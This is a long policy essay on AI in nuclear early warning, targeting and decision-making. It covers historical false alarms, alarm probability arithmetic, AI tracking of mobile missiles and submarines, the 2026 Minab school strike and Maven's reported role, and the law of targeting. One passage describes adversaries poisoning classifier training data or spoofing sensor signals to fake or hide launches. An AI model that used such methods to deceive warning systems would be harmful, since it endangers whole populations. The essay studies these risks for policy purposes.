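Because the fault came after the analysis, even a perfect classifier of sensor data would have missed it. Officers recognised the error within minutes because the satellites and radars that sent data directly to the command posts showed no sign of an attack, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were getting different numbers. A fairly simple program could have made all three comparisons, which required no political insight, so there is a good case for software that monitors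 the warning system itself. When NORAD ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, the error recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Official accounts disagree about how dangerous this was. Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because people judged the data correctly before anyone did anything irrevocable. The GAO witness said that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both may be right. Nobody was about to order a launch, but bomber engines were running, and on 3 June the Pacific Command's flying command post took off. Soviet observers could have mistaken these steps for preparation to attack.

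In 1983, faulty sensor data caused a false alarm in the Soviet Union. On 26 September, a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new system, and radar had not confirmed the launches. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

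A better classifier might catch this sort of error if its training data included similar reflections, but the data for a new system may not have included such an unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. Petrov relied on a belief about how a nuclear war would start, which the infrared data did not contain. Unlike the Americans in 1979, he could not take reassurance from the political situation, because relations were very bad and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. He could also have been wrong, since an attacker might well begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, and a program with Petrov's rule built in would dismiss them.

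Two other alarms led to threat assessment conferences in this period. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a launch and a point of impact. A modern classifier would have a good chance of identifying the object correctly. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed for a while to be heading for the United States. A classifier would have been correct to call it a missile, but that would not have shown where it was going or why it had been fired.

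Better classification of sensor data would probably have prevented one of these five alarms, and possibly a second, Petrov's. Preventing most of the others would have required software that checked where a message came from. The GAO auditors wrote in 1981 that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

### How much an alarm should change a leader's mind

Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a hypothetical system detects 99% of attacks and, when there is no attack, raises a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. Suppose also that before an alarm there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way.

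Now imagine a million such occasions. There is an attack on 100 of them, and the system raises the alarm on 99. There is no attack on the other 999,900, but the system raises the alarm on about 1,000 of those too. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 9% chance of attack. The general rule is:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

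| Chance of attack before the alarm | False alarm rate | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

A tenfold cut in false alarms, which would be a great achievement for any classifier, raises the figure from 9% to about 50%. A tenfold rise in the prior, the starting chance of attack, has the same effect, and a bad month of diplomacy could cause that without any change to the sensors. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would only move the first figure in the table from 9.0% to 9.1%.

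Adding a second sensor helps more than most improvements to the first. Suppose a radar is as reliable as the satellites, its errors are independent of theirs, and any missile has had time to come within its range. If both raise the alarm, the 9% chance of attack rises to 99%. If the radar detects nothing, it falls to about 0.1%. In a crisis, with a prior of 1 in 100, a satellite alarm that the radar does not confirm still leaves about a 9% chance of attack, which a leader would find much harder to dismiss than 0.1%.

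Petrov's reasoning fits the same arithmetic. In September 1983, a Soviet officer might have put the prior probability of an attack as high as 1 in 100, so that an alarm would mean a 91% chance of attack. Petrov had no better sensor data than his computer, but he also had a view of what a real attack would look like. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms usually involve only a few, the chance of attack falls to about 9%.

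The confidence scores that the DIU wants could mislead for the same reason. If half the examples in a classifier's training data were attacks, it could give the alarm in the first row of the table a score of 99.9%, when the true figure would be 9%. An engineer can correct for this only by supplying a prior probability of an attack, which nobody can measure because no nuclear-armed state has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons.

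Agahi argues that AI can be good at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. That is true of a classifier that works only from tracks. A language model could also read diplomatic reports and intelligence and suggest its own prior, but it would have no more past cases to check its estimate against than a human adviser has. A crisis could also be counted twice, once in the software's score and again when the president takes the alarm more seriously because of the crisis. Whoever briefs the president would need to know which prior the score assumes.

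### Scarce data and deliberate deception

A common objection to machine learning in early warning is that there are no real attacks to learn from. Hruby and Miller see a significant risk of wrong output because training data is sparse and tests are limited and expensive. They add that people may struggle to notice such an error or to reach an independent answer in time.

One reply is that a classifier can learn to recognise missiles without examples of attacks. A missile's motor gives off the same heat in a test as in a war, and the Space Force records several real launches a month. Engineers can fill gaps with simulations based on the physics of rocket combustion. This argument is convincing for a single missile of a familiar type, but weaker for a mass attack, with hundreds of tracks close together, decoys among them, and sensors failing as the first warheads land. It is weakest for new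 weapons such as hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre in flight. Hruby and Miller warn that simulated data about these missiles is no substitute for large amounts of real data. Stengel says his company must add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appear, which it can do only after someone has learned about them.

The sensors that supply warning data also change. The Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its 1970s-era Defense Support Program as it prepares to field a new missile-warning system (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). A classifier trained on the old satellites' data may make different errors on the new system's data, so its developers will have to test it again.

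An opponent could also cause errors deliberately, by slipping misleading examples into the training data or altering a signal slightly so that the program misclassifies it. Hruby and Miller describe how an attacker could use such deception to hide a real launch, or a third party could use it to fake signals of a missile attack. A third party is the more worrying source of false alarms, since a nuclear-armed state has little reason to convince its opponent that it has just attacked.

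Two kinds of sensor are much harder to fool than one, as long as their data stay separate. Someone faking an attack would have to imitate both the heat of the launches and the radar tracks, at the right places and times. But if one program merges the data before anyone looks at them, an intruder may only need to fool that program. The errors are then no longer independent, so the calculation that turned 9% into 99% no longer holds.

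The 1980 system partly addressed this. The satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four main command posts as well as to NORAD for analysis, so officers could compare the raw detections with NORAD's version. They caught the faulty chip this way. Commanders should keep a channel that bypasses the merged display, even though a merged display may be easier to read under pressure.

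### Does AI give leaders more time?

How long a leader can wait depends on the missiles' flight time and on what would survive the strike. Vulnerable silos are one reason to hurry. Hart and Goldwater add that missiles from enemy submarines could quickly destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, leaving commanders to depend mostly on aircraft that had taken off in time. A leader who doubts that an order will get through later has a reason to give it now, even if the country's own submarines at sea are safe.

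AI could give a president more time to decide by speeding up the analysis of a warning. On Blair's timetable, three minutes pass between the first satellite detection and the warning teams' assessment, and any time saved there could be added to the president's seven minutes. Hruby and Miller write that giving more time to leaders who might launch under attack has long been thought to improve stability. They therefore expect AI to be stabilising when it works with today's satellites and radars, if governments manage the risks.

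Software cannot speed up radar confirmation in the same way, because a radar cannot track a missile that is still below its horizon. Hruby and Miller describe one way around this. If satellites had already observed preparations at a launch site, the system could alert leaders at the first sign of heat, and radar confirmation could follow while they deliberated. This would give leaders as much time as possible by alerting them when there was less evidence of an attack. In the illustrative example, the alarms that woke the president would have a 9% chance of being real instead of 99%, and there would be many more of them.

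Hypersonic missiles pose a similar trade-off. The longer a program tracks one in flight, the better it can predict the target, but the less time remains to respond.

The opposing argument is that commanders will use any time they save to act faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists longer decision time among AI's possible benefits and shorter decision time among its risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI could shorten decisions so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

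Officials' statements about speed give this argument some support. In a separate request for Space Force command software, the DIU wants faster coordination because opponents are using AI to "compress decision timelines". Colonel Stevie Medeiros, who commands the unit responsible for FORGE, said that quick use of the data was critical to "decision dominance". In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then in charge of defending North America, went further. Hruby and Miller report that he told Congress that people should supervise missile detection, though he was not speaking about launches, instead of approving each step, to benefit from the speed of machines.

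Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different situations. Once missiles are in the air, their flight time sets the deadline, and the attacker's software cannot shorten it. If the defender analyses the warning a minute faster, it has another minute for checking. In a conventional war between nuclear-armed states, the deadline depends on how fast the opponent moves. If both sides analyse and strike faster, neither has more time than before, and a false warning may arrive during events that already look like the start of a nuclear attack. Most decisions about nuclear use would probably come in a crisis or war of this kind.

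Commanders can also set rules for how to use the time. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. After the false alarms, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. This check slowed the response a little, but it would have caught the error. A government that adopts faster warning software could set a similar rule, such as requiring that the president receive data from a second sensor before anyone recommends a response. Without such a rule, leaders may not use the saved minutes to deliberate.

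AI may do more good by making it safer to wait than by speeding up warning. Hruby and Miller, who note that faster warning is not necessarily the best way to gain time, propose that AI could monitor the communications network and reroute messages around damage. A leader who trusts that orders will still get through after an attack has less need to decide before the warheads land. This use of AI also does not require a machine to judge whether an attack is real.

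### When a first strike would have most effect

The best time militarily for a first strike is usually before the opponent's forces disperse or launch. Mobile missiles are hard to destroy once they have left their bases, so a leader considering a strike who learns that crews are preparing to move could conclude that the opportunity is about to pass. Hruby and Miller cite a news report that the United States was developing AI to detect such preparations in satellite images.

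The same information can help a defender by giving it earlier notice of a possible attack and more time to consult. But preparations do not reveal intentions. A country that fears a first strike will disperse its missiles to protect them, and in a crisis this may look the same as preparing to fire. If dispersal is much more often defensive than aggressive, most correct detections of it will not mean an attack is coming, however good the image analysis is.

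Hruby and Miller name China and North Korea as especially vulnerable to this kind of detection because both rely on mobile missiles. They fear that countries with small arsenals would build more weapons, prepare to launch on warning or plan to strike first. Such countries could also use camouflage, which Hruby and Miller say might defeat image recognition more easily than it would deceive a human analyst. If the camouflage worked, an opposing leader might strike, believing that the software had found every launcher.

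## Where: choosing and finding targets

Someone must first choose what a nuclear strike should destroy and why, then work out where that target will be when the weapon arrives. Planners can locate silos and naval bases years in advance, but submarines and truck-mounted missile launchers move, so finding them is most of the difficulty. AI is better suited to finding targets than to choosing them.

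### What planners choose and what they calculate

American planners choose most nuclear targets in peacetime. Adaptive targeting means changing the plan as events unfold, for example by moving an aim point or dropping a target. The United States explored automating part of this in the late 1980s. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND Corporation study (Geist and Lohn, 2018), describes the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment. The project's rule-based software would have turned reconnaissance of Soviet mobile missiles into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews. The software would not have controlled any weapons, and people had already decided that the missiles were worth attacking.

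Planning mixes steps that a computer can largely do with steps that depend on what a government wants:

| Step | What it mostly involves |
|---|---|
| Decide what a strike should achieve | Judgement |
| Decide which kinds of target serve that purpose | Judgement, informed by intelligence |
| Check that a building is still what the file says it is | Data processing |
| Find a launcher or submarine | Data processing |
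| Match weapons and aim points to targets | Calculation |
| Estimate civilian deaths | Calculation, based on chosen assumptions |
| Decide whether those deaths are acceptable | Judgement |
| Decide what to spare | Judgement |

Some of the calculations contain judgements that are easy to miss. A planner who estimates deaths from blast alone will get a lower figure than one who also counts fire, which by von Hippel's estimate could burn twice the area that the blast destroys. A program uses whichever method its designers chose, and a president who sees only the total will not know whether it includes deaths from fire.

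The data cannot determine the purpose of a strike either. If a planner asks a program for the quickest way to paralyse an opponent's command system, it might put the national leadership at the top of the list, and by that measure it would be right. But the strike would kill the people who could agree to stop fighting. Officers and lawyers have time to notice this problem in peacetime, but if software produces a new option within a minute during a crisis, they may only have time to check the coordinates.

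### Location in place of explosive power

Halving a weapon's miss distance is worth as much against a silo as eight times the yield. Against a moving target, the time since someone last saw it matters in a similar way. If a launcher can drive in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle:

area = π × (speed × time)²

At 40 km/h, the circle grows like this:

| Minutes since the last sighting | Farthest the launcher could be | Area to search or attack |
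|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 km | 35 km² |
| 10 | 6.7 km | 140 km² |
| 30 | 20 km | 1,260 km² |

Suppose that one 100-kiloton warhead destroys any launcher within 3.3 km. Five minutes after a launcher is sighted, one warhead is enough. After thirty minutes, the attacker needs at least 36, and more in practice because the circles have to overlap. Covering the larger area with a single explosion would require six times the destructive radius. Because that radius grows with the cube root of yield, the warhead would need 216 times the yield, or about 22 megatons. A sighting 25 minutes fresher therefore helps the attacker more than any improvement in warhead design could. Against a hundred launchers, the attacker would need 100 warheads after five minutes and at least 3,600 after thirty, which is more than twice the number of deployed warheads that New START allowed each side.

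The example omits several factors. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which reduces the area they could be in, sometimes greatly. A crew may also stay parked, or reach a tunnel where a nearby explosion does less harm. Most importantly, a launcher can keep moving between the last sighting and the warhead's arrival. AI can shorten the time it takes to recognise a launcher in an image, but not the missile's flight time. If the flight takes thirty minutes, the launcher has thirty minutes to drive away even if the software spotted it instantly, unless the missile can receive new coordinates on the way.

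Geist and Lohn report results from a RAND model that includes these limits. With a flight time of ten minutes, covering one launcher took three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles were enough if fired from close by, and with flight times of a few minutes even conventional weapons might work. An attacker would therefore need forces near the launchers as well as good tracking. Such forces are hard to hide, so Geist and Lohn suggest that countries could make a verifiable agreement to keep them a certain distance away.

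### The case that hidden weapons are becoming easier to find

More accurate weapons have made hardened silos easier to destroy. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that a revolution in remote sensing has also undermined concealment, the other main protection for nuclear forces. They conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should avoid cutting its arsenal.

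AI could take this further because intelligence agencies collect more data than analysts can look at. In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubted that AI will end nuclear deterrence. But Winter-Levy accepts that AI is well suited to searching large numbers of images for launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a program on. He thinks software might shrink the area that an attacker has to search and bomb by orders of magnitude.

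Geist and Lohn argue that better tracking could unsettle deterrence even if no machine ever controls a weapon. If another country seems able to track their mobile launchers, Russia and China can no longer count on being able to retaliate. That country may not intend to attack, but they cannot be sure, and it can use their fear to pressure them in a crisis. Like a country with a small arsenal, they might then build more weapons or fire first. Conventional weapons that could destroy launchers would make this worse, because threats to use them are much more believable than nuclear threats.

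The tracking system can be dangerous without working, because an opponent only has to believe that it might work. Geist and Lohn suspect that a system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that does. Nobody would fear a system that plainly failed, but if it might work, its owner can overrate it and attack, or the opponent can overrate it and panic.

Geist and Lohn's main evidence that governments react this way comes from Russia. Moscow had planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones, but it then invested in the Sarmat, a new heavy silo missile that would be unlikely to survive a first strike without a defence system around its silo. They interpret this as a sign that Russian leaders had lost confidence in their mobile missiles and were moving towards launching under attack. This is plausible, but Russia was also worried about American missile defences,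 and a heavy missile that carries many warheads is a natural way to counter them.

Experts at RAND's 2017 workshops for the study disagreed about the technology. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a country track and target an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent researcher on programs that generate fake examples, thought countries could fool any such system. AI has improved enormously since then, so neither forecast is strong evidence today. The argument about fear depends much less on how well the technology works.

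### Netting, deep water and the last survivor

The crews of mobile launchers have simple ways to hide. They can park under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting, and drive in short bursts at night or under cloud. Lalwani cites the physicist Thomas MacDonald, who also suggests using decoys and hanging nets over whole stretches of road. If a country has 50 launchers and 200 convincing decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has to hit 250 vehicles. Crews can also drive faster, and by the formula above, doubling their speed quadruples the area they could be in. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's, although the RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that a defender could also use AI to plan better deception.

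Published figures on military image recognition are old, but they show why hiding helps. According to 2024 Pentagon data quoted by Military Times, the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer programs are very likely better, but a crew can still choose to move when conditions make it harder to identify.

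Submarines are harder still to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and only low-frequency sound travels far. The ocean distorts that sound, and growing commercial shipping adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says AI might still help by combining sonar with sensors that detect the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, satellite radar scans for faint surface wakes, and fleets of underwater drones.

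Several obstacles to finding submarines would remain. Most underwater drones can't operate for long and can communicate secretly only over short distances, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. Some sensors would have to be in waters where the opponent could sabotage them. A navy can jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through a loudspeaker as a decoy, and Russia and China can guard the waters near home where their submarines mostly operate. The researcher Tom Stefanick, whom Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

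Submarines have been vulnerable before, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The United States never came close to being able to destroy them all, but a country's submarines can evidently lose much of their concealment for years.

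An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly everything at once. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could be enough to ruin the attacker. The arithmetic is harsh for launchers too. Suppose that the attacker destroys each one with the same probability, and that the outcomes are independent:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 50 |
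|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Real outcomes would be correlated. If one decoy fools the software, similar decoys elsewhere probably will too, so the attacker might destroy everything or miss a large share. This makes the odds harder to know in advance.

The attacker also cannot rehearse a strike on every submarine, silo and launcher in another country. It could check some of its tracking in peacetime, for instance by predicting where a launcher will appear and then looking, but the opponent would save its best deceptions for a war. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. A sensible president would ask how anyone could know this, and nobody would have a good answer without a full test.

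These replies assume that the defender has time to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could change the balance, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that very fast progress could create dangerous periods. A defender would notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but might not notice that the rival had found a much better way to analyse data it already collected, and so might not know to deploy more decoys. Winter-Levy expects that even then, testing, bureaucracy and political caution would slow the attacker down.

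Together, the replies are strong in Russia's case, because it has many launchers as well as submarines and silos, but much weaker for a country with a small arsenal. In the table, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would probably destroy all of a force of ten, but almost certainly not all of a force of fifty. North Korea is also small and close to the sea and to South Korea, so an attacker could keep weapons a few minutes away. But Geist and Lohn point out that Russia and China would worry about any system built to track a smaller country's launchers, because it might later work against theirs.

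### Does better tracking make war more or less likely?

AI may let an attacker destroy most but not all of an enemy's nuclear arsenal, and strategists disagree about how much that would be worth. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant view among academics is that it would be worth very little, because even 10% of Russian or Chinese weapons would devastate the United States. The other view, known as damage limitation, has long been US policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think opponents will take US threats more seriously if they believe the United States could limit the damage.

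The first view implies that partial success should not tempt an attacker. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from a 2023 symposium, reports the optimists' argument that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, since a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. But the defender may not trust the attacker to be so easily frightened, and its precautions can be dangerous. Winter-Levy's examples are using radios less, letting lower-ranking officers order a launch in case communications fail, and driving launchers faster, which leads to more accidents.

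Better intelligence could also reduce tensions. Geist and Lohn reason that countries have less to fear from a surprise attack if nobody can prepare one in secret. Allies who can see this need less reassurance, so the United States might manage with fewer weapons, which would reassure its opponents. For this to work, both sides would need equally good intelligence, benign intentions and justified confidence in the system, conditions that Geist and Lohn call fortuitous. Their workshop participants thought that the riskiest time comes just after a new capability appears, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

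Rivals who want to track each other's missiles are unlikely to meet these conditions. Better tracking of retaliatory forces would therefore help an attacker hit its targets but would probably also make nuclear war more likely. Keeping a list of fixed targets accurate carries much less of this risk, because everyone already knows where the large bases are. A conventional strike in 2026 showed how badly wrong such a list can be.

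### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that more than 120 children were killed, while *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from Just Security, reports at least 165 deaths among children, teachers and parents. Missile fragments matched Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in the war. The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

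Old data is the best-established cause. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed that between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off from the base, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's record labelled the building a military target when the record reached Central Command, according to The New York Times (2026). Officers then worked out the coordinates from that record, apparently without checking it against recent images.

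There are two accounts of the warnings that might have prevented the strike. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), relays American press reports from September that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main military database. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the targeting platform itself contained alerts. Both accounts may be true, but they call for different remedies. Software that connected the two systems could have brought the analyst's note to the people choosing targets, but if officials were already ignoring alerts, another one might not have helped.

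AI's role in the Iran school strike is disputed. The Pentagon's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Early reports mostly cleared it, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for the error. By September, according to reports relayed by 凤凰网, Pentagon investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes, because some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, and says the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

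These statements are compatible, because a program can pass on a wrong label and recommend the target, and an officer can then approve it, assuming the program has checked it. The public does not know what Maven displayed or what the approving officer saw. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

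Outdated records caused disasters long before AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an old map. AI lets a staff process more targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If one record in 500 were wrong, a list that long would contain about two mistakes, and officers working at that speed would have little chance of finding them.

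Yet AI could probably have caught the error at Minab. Comparing a target's label with recent images is tedious work that people tend to skip, and a sports field beside brightly painted walls is not hard to recognise. Nuclear planners could use software in this way with little danger. For fixed targets, they have months to review what the program flags, and a false alarm wastes an hour of an analyst's time. Of all the uses of AI in targeting, this one seems most likely to give decisions a sounder basis without raising the risk of war.

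However, it would do less to protect civilians in a nuclear strike than in a conventional one. An accurate record would have kept a Tomahawk from hitting the school, but a 100-kiloton warhead aimed correctly at the naval base next door would have destroyed the school anyway.

### What the law asks of a target that software proposes

The laws of war restrict what a country may attack, and Just Security sets out the rules most relevant to targeting. Distinction allows forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if planners expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target and spare civilians. Much of the wording comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security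 describes the relevant provisions as customary law that binds it anyway. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons and that using them would generally be unlawful. The court could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

Under the principle of distinction, whether a building is a lawful target depends on what it is at the time of the attack. A strike option may be months old when a president picks it, and nobody can re-check hundreds of targets in seven minutes, so software would have to check them continuously. The software would estimate the probability that a site is military, but the law sets no figure at which a site becomes a lawful target. In case of doubt, planners must presume that a place normally used by civilians, such as a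 school, is civilian, so someone would have to decide whether a 90% probability leaves doubt.

Better tracking could considerably reduce the harm to civilians. In a region with 100 people per square kilometre, about 126,000 people live in the 1,260 square kilometres a launcher could reach in half an hour, but only 3,500 live in the area it could reach in five minutes. A strike on the smaller area is much easier to defend legally as proportionate. It is also much easier to carry out, so better tracking makes an attack on mobile missiles more tempting.

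Software can estimate the civilian deaths that the proportionality test weighs against military advantage, but it cannot determine how many would be excessive. The advantage of destroying a launcher depends on whether its crew would otherwise have fired, and on what its missile would have hit. A program that ranks targets by expected benefit needs a number for how heavily to weigh civilian deaths against destroyed launchers. Whoever sets that number makes the legal and moral judgement, possibly years before the crisis and without knowing anything about it.

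The duty to take precautions covers whatever is feasible, so it may become stricter as software improves. A government could say that checking every target against this week's images was impractical when it took many analysts, but that excuse is much weaker if a program can do it overnight. A lawyer's approval does not replace this check. Just Security points out that in the Minab case, a legal review based on the outdated classification would not have revealed the mistake.

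Lawyers disagree about how serious such a failure is. Just Security thought a war crimes prosecution was unlikely on the facts then known, because it would have to show intent and knowledge, and suggested that charges of dereliction of duty were more realistic. But in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, that the mission ruled out a stray missile meant for the base and concluded that the school building was the intended target. That fits the account of an outdated record. The mission's standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, but if it is right about the law, officers who attack a target relying on a database entry they could have checked may be committing a crime, even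 if they believe the entry.

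## Whether: facts, predictions and values in the choice to use nuclear weapons

A president with an accurate list of targets still has to decide whether to attack any of them. If the United States were losing a conventional war over Taiwan, the president might consider a few nuclear strikes on the Chinese invasion fleet. The decision would depend partly on facts, such as how much of the fleet was still afloat. It would also depend on predictions, above all of how China would respond, and on values, because someone has to decide how bad defeat would be and how much worse a nuclear war would be.

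| Kind of question | Example | What could show that an answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Have China's mobile missiles left their bases? | A satellite image |
| Prediction | Would China answer a nuclear strike with one of its own? | What happens next, but only for the option the president picks |
| Value | Is avoiding defeat worth a 1 in 200 risk of general nuclear war? | No measurement |

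Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, similarly divide decisions into data, prediction, judgement and action. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, and by judgement they mean deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. They argue that as machines make prediction easier, human judgement becomes more valuable, because decisions need both. They expect machines to do best where data is plentiful and the goals are clear, as in logistics, and people to do best where data is sparse and the judgement is difficult, as in strategy and command. The decision to use nuclear weapons is an extreme case of the second kind. AI has improved enormously since 2020, but it still lacks a record of past nuclear wars to learn from, and better software does not settle what a country should value.

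In practice, facts, predictions and values are mixed together. An officer who reports that a strike would succeed is making a prediction, but has also decided what counts as success.

### The argument for AI advice

In his Heritage Foundation article, Robert Peters concludes that if AI models can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use them. The argument has four steps: the choice to use nuclear weapons depends on predictions, AI can improve those predictions, leaders can use the improved predictions, and better predictions lead to better choices.

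Almost everyone would agree that the choice to use nuclear weapons depends on predictions, except those who think using them is wrong whatever the consequences. Peters says that nuclear strategy is about how an adversary will respond in extreme and largely unprecedented situations. That makes good predictions very valuable but very hard to produce.

The model Peters imagines would combine profiles of individual Chinese leaders with their assumed objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side thinks is at stake. As an example of its output, Peters invents a forecast of China's response to an American conventional strike that destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. The forecast gives a 68% chance that China attacks American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons, a 20% chance that it does nothing, a 10% chance that it destroys the base in Guam with a nuclear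 weapon, and a 2% chance that it launches a nuclear strike on Hawaii.

Together, these make a 12% chance of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. Planners who had thought the strike was safe because it was conventional would want to know this, especially as China bases missile submarines on Hainan and might think the United States was trying to disarm it. If the forecast were sound, it would better inform the decision and might make nuclear war less likely.

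Peters also imagines a case in which China has already used a nuclear weapon and the president has ordered a nuclear reply that should not widen the war. The commander would use the model to estimate which of several strikes was most likely to end the fighting and which was most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear response. Commanders would treat the results as one input among others, and Peters rejects letting AI choose targets or courses of action.

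### How small the risk would have to be

A simple calculation shows how much the prediction has to achieve. Let losing the conventional war cost 1. Suppose that limited nuclear use rescues the situation at a cost of 0.2 if the war stays limited, and that general nuclear war costs 100. These numbers are only for illustration. If p is the chance that limited use leads to general war, then:

expected loss from limited use = 0.2 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = 0.2 + 99.8p

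Accepting defeat is a loss of 1, so limited use has the lower expected loss only if p is below 0.8 ÷ 99.8, or about 0.8%. If general war is a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.08%.

Nobody can measure p, the probability that a limited nuclear war becomes general, because nuclear-armed states have never fought such a war. To be 95% confident from experience alone that p is below 0.8%, a statistician would need to see about 370 limited nuclear wars in a row without any becoming general. For 0.08%, it would take about 3,700.

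Nobody can calculate how much worse general war would be than losing, either. Counting only deaths, a nuclear war that kills 100 million of a country's people is 5,000 times as bad as a lost war that kills 20,000, which would put the threshold at about 0.016%. Someone who also cares about the freedom of the people in the lost territory might choose a smaller ratio, while someone who counts the opponent's dead or future generations might choose a much larger one. This disagreement can move the threshold by a factor of ten or more, and better forecasting cannot settle it.

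The calculation also leaves out a good deal. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Limited use has the lower expected loss if p is below |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.8% |
| General war costs 1,000 | 0.08% |
| Limited use fails to turn the war half the time, and failure costs 1.2 | 0.3% |
| The losing side could get a settlement that costs 0.4 | 0.2% |
| Holding back carries its own 1% risk of general war | 1.8% |

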